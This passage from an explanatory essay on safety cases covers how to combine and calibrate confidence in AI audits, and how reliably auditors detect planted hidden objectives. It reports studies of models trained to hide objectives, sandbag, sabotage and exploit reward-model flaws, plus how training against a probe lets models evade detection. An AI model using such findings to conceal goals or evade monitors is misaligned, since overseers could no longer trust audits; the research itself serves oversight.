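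That is an odd result, because testing alone gave 95%. If the methods turn out to overlap, the test results are still there. An assessor who fell back on testing in that case would calculate

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%

Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim makes sense when the conclusion depends on that claim, as when an argument needs its list of hazards to be complete. It gives too low a figure when two methods each support the whole conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a better default for people who can't justify independence: treat the weaker method's support as contained in the stronger's, and use the higher of the two figures. For the probe and the autoencoder, that would be 90%.

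Auditors who want to claim more can measure how often their methods fail on the same models, using models with planted objectives. Suppose each of two methods misses the objective in 10 of 100 such models. If the failures are independent, both methods should miss it in about one model. If both miss it in the same eight, using both is little better than using one. The test would take little extra work, since auditors need the same experiment to estimate a detection rate. It can't reveal shared failures that occur only with objectives unlike the planted ones.

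For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which judgements depend on which others, with a probability table for each judgement. A safety case doesn't record those dependencies, so nobody can generate the network from it automatically. They add that just drawing the diagram should show whether the simpler rules are good enough.

### What NASA found in twelve methods

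The most thorough criticism of confidence arithmetic comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They altered the published examples of 12 methods and found counterexamples to nine. The other three had no worked example suitable for this test.

Graydon and Holloway's most worrying finding is that strong evidence about most hazards can hide a failure on one. In their example, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers have dealt with all of them scores 0.801. They then supposed that the proof for one hazard was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover. The score fell only to 0.765. In another variant, operating records showed that a hazard was occurring far more often than the argument allowed, and the score was still 0.777. The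 argument would have passed in both cases. By the same arithmetic, an audit that cleared 20 harmless features and mislabelled the one harmful feature would score almost as high as a flawless audit.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that the score depends on how engineers count hazards. They merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be a mistake. The method weights all hazards equally, so the three remaining scores (0.8, 0.05 and 0.815) average 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21, the original number of hazards, instead of 3 gives 0.079.

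The objection still holds after the correction, since a change in bookkeeping shouldn't reduce anyone's confidence that much. It applies especially to explanations based on sparse autoencoders, because researchers choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and therefore how many features they have to clear.

Another method rates the people who compiled a list of hazards, partly by asking whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who are known to be incompetent but who work independently and have attended the right training. The answer is yes, because there is plenty of information on their competence, even though all of it is unfavourable. The method could therefore give their list a very high rating.

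In another counterexample, two systems have the same four failure rates and the same four severities, but paired differently. The catastrophic failure is among the rarest in one system and the most common in the other, which makes the second system at least 100,000 times riskier. The method rates the systems identically because it summarises frequency and severity separately before combining them, which discards the pairing. The panel's averages similarly discarded the information about which auditor doubted what.

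### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their new rules, like most others, respond only weakly to one bad item among many. But they argue that a worthless proof would fail the logic check before anyone calculated anything.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side-claim. Because the argument depends on this claim, they multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in it. If engineers are 90% confident that they have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confident that the list is complete, the result is 76.5%. If they have almost no confidence in the list, the result is close to zero, whereas in the method that Graydon and Holloway criticised, confidence in the system hardly fell when confidence in the list collapsed.

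The reply about counting hazards is less complete. Two claims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived because an argument normally divides in a natural way, and they say each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Using their own weights is a better answer. If the ten pieces share the original claim's half of the weight, the average is still 72.5%. Assessors would have to set the weights by the danger involved, though, rather than weight every item equally.

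The logic check is good at catching plainly worthless evidence but less reliable at catching a shaky claim. Nineteen equally weighted claims at 99% and one at 60% average 97%, and a busy assessor might let the 60% claim through. A 48% claim did get through in the illustrative seven-day argument. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the old rules as warning signs, and they are still useful here. The product for the same 20 claims is about 50%, and such a large gap between the average and the product is a sign that something needs investigating.

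Bloomfield and Rushby's reply doesn't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway most wanted. Only two of the 12 methods had any empirical support. One method's inventors had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other's had asked 21 safety experts for their opinions. Graydon and Holloway proposed testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby derive their rules from probability theory and illustrate them with examples. That is a good reason to think the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that overseers who use it make better decisions.

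### Sound papers and an overconfident conclusion

Dependence becomes a bigger problem when the evidence is a whole body of research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next model is safe. A person, or eventually an agent, then combines the results into an overall estimate of the risk that the new model is scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if every paper behind it were correct within its stated uncertainty.

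They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the new model isn't scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look very unlikely. But they might all assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the error undermines the evidence from all ten.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten papers each leave a 30% doubt about the conclusion. Multiplying these doubts gives a combined doubt of about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the papers' shared theory is false and they therefore support nothing, the combined doubt is about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. This can happen even if none of the papers contains a mistake that a reviewer could have found.

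Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such dependence worse. Agents may share weights, training data and training processes, so they are likely to make the same errors. Human reviewers also share biases, and papers may use the same methods, including a single interpretability technique. Agents can also produce far more papers than people, which makes the connections harder to trace. An assessor could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

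Checking pairs of papers for dependence isn't enough, because a larger group can be dependent even when no two papers in it are. How the papers depend on each other can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time. In most sciences, later experiments would expose an overconfident estimate, but in AI safety the first clear sign might be harm from a model already in use.

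The paper contains no measurements, so it leaves open how strongly such errors are correlated in practice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can make accurate predictions about sets of related events. They also mention the belief networks that Bloomfield and Rushby use, but these can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

An assessor can at least list the main assumptions behind a body of evidence and count how many results would fail if each assumption were false. If ten audit results all rely on the same sparse autoencoder, the safety case should treat a possible flaw in that autoencoder as a single doubt about all ten.

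## Whether raters agree and are calibrated

Every rule for combining confidence starts from figures that somebody supplied, such as 90% for a probe or 48% for monitoring. Raters agree if they would give the same figures, and they are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Agreement is far easier to measure because it takes only a second rater, whereas calibration requires someone to know the right answers.

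### Measuring agreement and calibration

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, but it flatters raters who nearly always give the same answer. Suppose two auditors each pass 90 explanations out of 100. If they chose at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

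κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the auditors agree on 86 explanations, κ is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. κ is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges. On a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, a judge that matched human experts 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48.

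The Brier score compares stated probabilities with what happened. If *pᵢ* is the probability that a rater gave to claim *i*, and *θᵢ* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *θᵢ*)²

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two auditors rate ten explanations. Both are 90% confident that the first five are faithful and 90% confident that the other five are not, and all ten judgements are wrong. Their kappa is 1, but each has a Brier score of 0.9², or 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

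The Brier score also depends on discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. If 30% of explanations fail, an auditor who gives every explanation a 30% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help identify which explanations fail.

### Fifty copies of one model

In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues wanted a reproducible way to estimate probabilities for safety cases, so they replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the instances 40 roles, such as technology futurist and macroeconomist, and used a setting that makes answers more varied. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more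 weight to instances whose estimates had changed little.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 selected yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended and all since resolved. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the Metaculus forecasters. Barrett and colleagues think the comparison put their panel at a disadvantage, because the human forecasters could use months of later news. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and good calibration on cautious estimates doesn't show that it was better at telling which events would happen. General forecasting questions also don't much resemble the doubts in a safety case.

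The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in a template cyber-misuse case were to hold up. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times:

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown | 67% | 6 points |
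| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

The three defeaters not shown had estimates between 62% and 69%. Barrett and colleagues present the small spread as a benefit of the method, and it does show that others who ran the same procedure would get similar figures.

Agreement between reruns is very little evidence that the figures are right. If each instance's estimate is off by a random 20 points, the average of 50 is off by only about 3. But if all 50 are also 30 points too low because they learned from the same data, the average will still be 30 points too low in every rerun. The 19% for scheming came from a model whose training data ended in October 2023, so all ten runs lack any later evidence. The defeaters come from a template, not a released system, so there is no outcome to check the figures against.

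A wide spread may be more informative than a narrow one. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to disagree more when it was wrong, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053).

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The worry that AI researchers might share errors lacked measurements when the UK's AI Security Institute raised it. For language models that act as judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, have now supplied some. Their judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers checked the choices against trusted labels. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much independent information as

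*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges. Ten judges built from five openly available models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. If the errors of Barrett and colleagues' 50 instances had a correlation of 0.4, the panel would be worth about 2.4 judges, and adding more instances could never raise that above 2.5. The 0.4 is an assumption, but Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

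Using more accurate judges doesn't make their errors independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each 91–93% accurate on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Even so, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, more than any other panel in the comparison, including a mixed panel of 11 judges that provided far more independent information. An overseer should therefore prefer the accurate judges but not treat their unanimity as three separate confirmations.

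Other biases matter when a developer uses its own model to grade explanations. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that only choose among fixed options, and found that the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

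Repeating a judgement doesn't expose such biases. Norman and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun, with a reliability above 0.95, yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Most newer and larger models had much less of this bias, and none of the 21 models had more than a slight preference for longer answers. Performance also varied by task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the chatbot comparisons and twentieth on questions with objectively correct answers. A judge's record on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge explanations of models.

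### Raters of papers and raters of features

The survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers shows how much a headline figure can depend on the rater. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, place each claim's method and wording on the causal ladder. Seven models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then repeated this with the same instructions.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle many raters and ordered categories. Alpha was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, against a preset target of 0.6. The share of claims that a model classed as overstated ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 itself classed 42% as overstated with the fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original survey. Alpha for the models' stated confidence was only 0.11, so one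 model's confidence was a poor guide to another's.

A fact-check of 43 claims from 12 papers found that 84% needed no correction. Most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared, and two concerned the method. This is reassuring about the basic record, but it can't settle the disputed judgement of whether "encodes" overstates a result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe the agreement among models as a check on consistency, not validity, since the models all learned from the same literature.

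People did no better on a similar task. Two human coders read summaries of 30 papers for Lin and Liu. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions to 0.56 on the type of claim in the abstract. The researchers counted either 19 or 26 of the papers as using a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

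Agreement is higher when the task is narrower. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated explanations of 40 sparse-autoencoder features with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.84. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed raters five passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked them to find the odd one out. Two people's scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. *RouterInterp* (2026), a small study of explanations for another part of a model, also found that people agreed with a model judge about as well as with each other. But deciding whether an explanation supports a safety claim, as an auditor must, is closer to the coders' task than to finding an odd passage.

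### When a rater's accuracy can be checked

Anyone can check a judgement about a feature by running the model and seeing whether the feature activates. Researchers can also count raters' errors by having them label things with known answers. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether images contained simple concepts such as a lizard, and found an error rate of about 13%.

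A 13% error rate can make most marks wrong when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 images in 10,000 contain a lizard. Workers with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 of the others, so only about 6% of their marks would be right. If three workers who err independently all mark the same image, the chance that it contains a lizard is still only about 75%. Because Oikarinen and colleagues know the error rate, they can use this kind of calculation to turn several ratings into a probability, which works better than taking a majority vote.

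Accuracy can also be misleading if raters could answer correctly without using the explanation. In one common test, a language model receives an explanation of a feature and a passage with some words or word fragments marked, then labels the marked parts as fitting the explanation or not. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs of this test on Neuronpedia, a public website of features. The site had cropped 91% of the activating passages so that the strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle was marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

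Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. The models don't seem to have relied on the shortcut either, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a score is poor evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can beat it. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule alongside the score and checking what happens when the explanations are shuffled. On passages cut at random points, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it had the right explanations and 0.01 when it had the wrong ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give another reason for such controls in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, features from trained and untrained models got similar automatic scores.

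### How well language models weigh scientific evidence

The largest test of calibration comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues turned published data into about 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. A model sees up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment they withhold from the model.

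Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Half of the hypotheses were true, and the models' probabilities were too low overall.

Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's estimate, and all the models overreacted. The worst was the small model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. On average, when a result led it to multiply its odds by 100, it should have less than doubled them. The frontier models overreacted less, but an overseer who asked one to update a safety estimate after each audit finding would probably see swings that were too large.

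Training Qwen3 on hypotheses with known answers helped, and its best version reached a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.82. Simply rescaling a model's stated probabilities also improved calibration, but that too requires known answers.

The form of the evidence can affect a model's confidence as much as its content does. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. Depending on the model, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses when given as a list, and 9 to 151 when given as a count. The gap between the two formats nearly disappeared when a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning. A developer who summarised an audit could therefore change a model rater's confidence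 even if the findings stayed the same.

### Too few failures to learn from

Biologists can check a prediction by running the withheld experiment. For the claim that a model has no hidden harmful objective, the nearest equivalent is to release the model and wait to see whether it causes harm. Serious failures are rare, so a run of good outcomes does little to show whether the auditors' estimates are correct. Suppose auditors give each of 20 models a 1% chance of being unsafe, and none causes harm. The chance of this record is 82% if the auditors are right, and still 36% if the true risk is 5% for each model.

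The Brier score is nearly useless here too. If one model in 100 is unsafe, an auditor who always gives a 1% chance that a model is unsafe scores 0.0099. An auditor who always gives 0% scores 0.0100, which is barely worse, despite being certain that every unsafe model is safe.

Outcomes are also missing in a biased way. If the overseer holds a model back, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm, and a hidden objective in a released model might go unnoticed for years.

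Auditors can get much more practice with claims lower in the argument. Before running a new test, they could state the probability that a circuit will stay above 80% faithfulness under a different ablation method, or that a feature's label will hold on fresh text. They would know the answers within days and could make hundreds of such forecasts. Good calibration on these questions would make their estimates of the measured claim more credible. The step from the measured claim to the safety claim would still depend on untested judgements.

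### Practising on models with known flaws

Models with planted flaws, such as the sleeper agents, come closest to filling this gap. Their makers can score auditors' probabilities and count the flaws they miss. The set should include models without planted flaws, or auditors could do well by suspecting every model.

We don't know whether auditors who are well calibrated on practice models stay calibrated on real ones. One obstacle is that flaws may be rarer in real models. Suppose half of the practice models are flawed, and a warning sign is nine times as likely in a flawed model as in a sound one. Auditors learn, correctly, that a practice model with the sign has a 90% chance of being flawed. If only 1% of real models are flawed, a real model with the sign has about an 8% chance. Auditors could easily correct for this if they knew how common hidden objectives were in real models, but the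 audit is meant to find that out.

Real flaws may also look different from planted ones. An objective that arises by accident, rather than from training somebody designed, might be fainter, or spread across the model in a way that leaves no such sign.

In the biology experiments, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas and tested it on a third. Its probabilities stayed sensible, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Measured by the Brier score, it kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of a model trained on all three areas, depending on which area was tested. The finding about its probabilities may be too optimistic, because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every area. Auditors who practised on planted flaws might likewise keep giving reasonable-looking percentages when they can no longer spot the dangerous models.

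Researchers could test this by letting auditors practise on some kinds of planted flaw, then scoring them on kinds they had never seen. They could also vary the share of flawed models without telling the auditors. Auditors who stayed calibrated would deserve some trust when they judge real models, though less than their test scores alone would justify.

### Whether a verdict avoids the problem

A supporter of pass-fail judgements might conclude that auditors should stop giving probabilities, since an auditor who says only "pass" can't give a probability that is 20 points too high.

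However, raters don't seem to agree more on verdicts than on grades. In *From Input to Output*, the two people's kappa was 0.84 for their full ratings and 0.83 after the researchers converted those ratings to passes and fails. In the survey of 186 claims, agreement was 0.56 on how far each claim overstated its evidence and 0.55 on whether it did so at all. The measures differ slightly, so these comparisons are approximate.

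Pass-fail verdicts also depend on calibration, because someone has to set the pass mark. Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well but gave probabilities that were too low, so a pass mark of 50% would have rejected many true ones. Someone could lower the mark, but they would need known outcomes to decide how far. An overseer who receives a "pass" must still estimate the chance that the model is unsafe before comparing it with the cut-off for release, and without a record of past verdicts they would have to guess.

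One practical advantage of verdicts is that they are easier to check when few outcomes are known. With 100 practice models, half of them flawed, auditors who give verdicts can estimate each of their two error rates from 50 cases. If they use a ten-point scale, they have only about ten cases for each grade, too few to tell whether judgments graded 80% are right about 80% of the time. Until there are many more practice models, a scale with three or four grades is probably the finest anyone can check. Whichever they use, auditors should publish how often each verdict or grade has been wrong, on what kinds of model, and how common flaws were among those models.

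## How far a partial explanation should move an overseer

An overseer can use an audit's published error rates to work out how much its result should change their mind. Suppose an overseer thinks before the audit that there is a 10% chance the model has a hidden harmful objective. On practice models, the auditors found 70% of planted objectives and raised false alarms on 5% of sound models.

### Updating on the result

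Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a harmful objective, and the auditors would flag 70 of those and miss 30. Of the 900 sound models, they would flag 45 and clear 855. They would therefore clear 885 models, 30 of which have a harmful objective, so a clean result lowers the chance of a harmful objective from 10% to about 3.4%. They would flag 115 models, 70 of which have one, so a flag raises the chance from 10% to about 61%.

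The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If *H* is the hypothesis that the model has a harmful objective and *E* is the result of the audit, then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

The same equation holds for "not *H*", and dividing one by the other removes P(*E*):

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)]

The new odds are the old odds, here 1 to 9, times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is 0.70 / 0.05, or 14, for an alarm and 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, for a clean result.

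The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, considered the subject almost as important as probability itself. Ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the weight in decibans, a unit Alan Turing named, and the weights of independent findings add up. A 10% chance is −9.5 decibans. The clean result lowers this by 5 to −14.5, and an alarm would raise it by 11.5 to about 2.

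An overseer whose cut-off for release is 1% needs −20 decibans, and the clean result covers just under half of the distance. To cover all of it in one audit, the auditors would need a detection rate *d* for which

(1/9) × (1 − *d*) / 0.95 = 1/99

This gives a *d* of about 91%. Even eliminating false alarms would hardly help, since a clean result would still leave a 3.2% chance. A second audit with the same error rates would lower the chance to 1.1%, but only if its misses were independent of the first audit's.

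The 10% starting point is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. An overseer who started at 50% would still be at 24% after the same clean result. But overseers who start at different points can agree on the likelihood ratio, so the auditors can report their error rates and leave the starting point to whoever makes the decision.

### What a pass-fail report would hide

If the auditors report only "pass", the overseer can't tell how much the result is worth. With the same 10% starting point and 5% false-alarm rate, a pass could mean any of the following:

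| Detection rate | Chance of a harmful objective after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 91% | 1.0% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

Auditors with a 5% detection rate flag unsafe models no more often than sound ones, so neither a flag nor a pass from them is useful evidence about a model's safety. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes a similar point about behavioural tests by comparing two tests with a 97% pass rate, one that catches 60% of failures and one that catches 99%. If neither test raises false alarms, the true failure rate is about 5% for the first and 3% for the second.

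A pass can also cover both results that should raise an overseer's suspicion and results that should lower it. Suppose the auditors give each model a suspicion score and raise an alarm only above a cut-off. Among models with a harmful objective, 70% score above the cut-off, 20% just below it and 10% far below it. Among sound models, the shares are 5%, 10% and 85%. A model that passes with a score just below the cut-off has an 18% chance of having a harmful objective, nearly double the chance before the audit. For a model far below the cut-off, the chance is 1.3%. The 3.4% chance for a passing model is an average over both groups, so an overseer who heard only "pass" might be reassured by a result that should have worried them.

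The auditors could solve the problem in the table by printing their error rates next to the verdict. To separate the near misses from the clear passes, they would need a third category, which would turn the pass-fail verdict into a grade.

### Why 80% explained is not 80% safe

None of these calculations used the fact that the auditors can explain 80% of the behaviour they studied. That 80% would be their detection rate for harmful objectives only if those objectives were spread evenly through the behaviour and the auditors recognised every one they came across.

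An objective that rarely acts could do so only on inputs the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose the model misbehaves on 1,000 inputs in a million. If the 80% is behavioural coverage, the explanation fails on 200,000 inputs, which could include all 1,000 where the model misbehaves. Coverage guarantees that the explanation covers some of the misbehaviour only when the unexplained share of inputs is smaller than the share with misbehaviour. At 99.95% coverage, the explanation would fail on 500 inputs, so it would have to cover at least half of the bad ones.

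Loss recovery is even less sensitive to rare behaviour. In the earlier example, the loss was 2 for the intact model and 7 with the activations blanked out. Suppose an explanation is perfect except that it leaves out the rare misbehaviour, which raises the loss by 10 on those inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the loss rises by only 0.01, and the explanation scores 99.8%.

A developer could avoid the problem by running only the explained part of the model and discarding the rest, along with anything hidden in it. With 80% explained, the stripped-down model would probably perform much worse. It might also still contain something hidden, because the exact strengths of the features in an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has read.

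### How often auditors find planted objectives

The 70% detection rate was an assumption. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how well real auditors perform. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. The model learned to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

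Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. They used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The result doesn't establish a general detection rate of 75%, because all the teams studied the same model and outside auditors may never see the training data.

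People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it had fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the audited model while developing the agents, so both figures may be unrepresentative.

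*AuditBench* extended the exercise to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditing agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. With ordinary chat it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this. One tool, which steered the target towards honesty, cut success to 22.3%, because steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

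How researchers trained the target model affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, and 22.2% on models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger kind.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) then reported a much better honesty-steering tool. With it, the agent found 83–91% of hidden behaviours in document-trained models, compared with 42–44% without steering. A measured detection rate can therefore reflect the current state of a tool as much as what is possible, although this result comes from document-trained models, which are the easier ones to audit.

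If these were the auditors' detection rates, a clean result would lower the overseer's 10% by very different amounts:

| Audit | Detection rate | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, hidden-objective model | 13% | 9.2% |
| Hardest group of 14 models, average over tools | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| Chat only, all 56 models | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Many agents pooled, hidden-objective model | 42% | 6.4% |
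| Best tool in the original benchmark, all 56 models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Improved steering, document-trained models | 83–91% | 1.0–1.9% |

The right-hand column still assumes a 5% false-alarm rate. These experiments couldn't supply one, because every model in them had something planted in it.

### Audits that included sound models

False alarms can make an audit fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another to audit. Two imitated sandbagging, in which a model hides its capabilities, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was.

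In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and flagged all three sound models. Five models are far too few to show how much an alarm should move an overseer, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate error rates. Taken literally, though, the results should have made an overseer *less* suspicious after an alarm, because the auditors flagged sound models at twice the rate of sandbaggers. When the auditors could also train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right.

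Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two sound ones. A human auditor had two hours to work from an automated agent's output. The auditor put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for the actual saboteurs and below 50% for the sound models.

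A perfect score on five models still leaves a lot of doubt about the auditors' true detection rate. Auditors with a rate of 37% would catch all three saboteurs about 5% of the time. To show by the same 5% standard that their rate is above 91%, auditors would have to catch 32 saboteurs in a row.

Working on its own, the automated agent caught one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts and averaged their scores. A graded report can therefore hide decisive evidence as completely as a pass-fail one, so an overseer should ask for the worst transcripts as well as the average score.

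### Whether the rates carry over to real models

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would also help them find natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with brief, narrow training. *AuditBench* notes that this changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find.

Planted models also differ in how much they reveal. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in a set of clinical models. It succeeded more often when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79 for audits that used no internal tools. Some of the apparent auditing skill therefore comes from how much the practice models disclose.

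An overseer can allow for this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the 70% applies to real models and a 50% chance that the auditors flag real harmful objectives no more often than they flag sound models. The average detection rate is then 37.5%, and a clean result lowers the 10% to only 6.8%.

### When developers train against the measure

The detection rate also falls if somebody uses the auditors' measure to shape the model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which a developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. In the example, 90% of aligned models pass a test and 90% of misaligned models fail it.

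The developer could try ideas at random, discard every model that fails and keep the first that passes. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so the model the developer keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned. Selecting models this way preserves the likelihood ratio of 9. The developer could instead penalise failure during training. If a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training will probably find that change, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1 and leaves the chance of alignment at about 10%.

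The same could happen with a probe. If half of the models that the auditors would have caught learned to evade the probe by being trained against it, the detection rate would drop from 70% to 35%, and a clean result would leave a 7.1% chance of a harmful objective instead of 3.4%.

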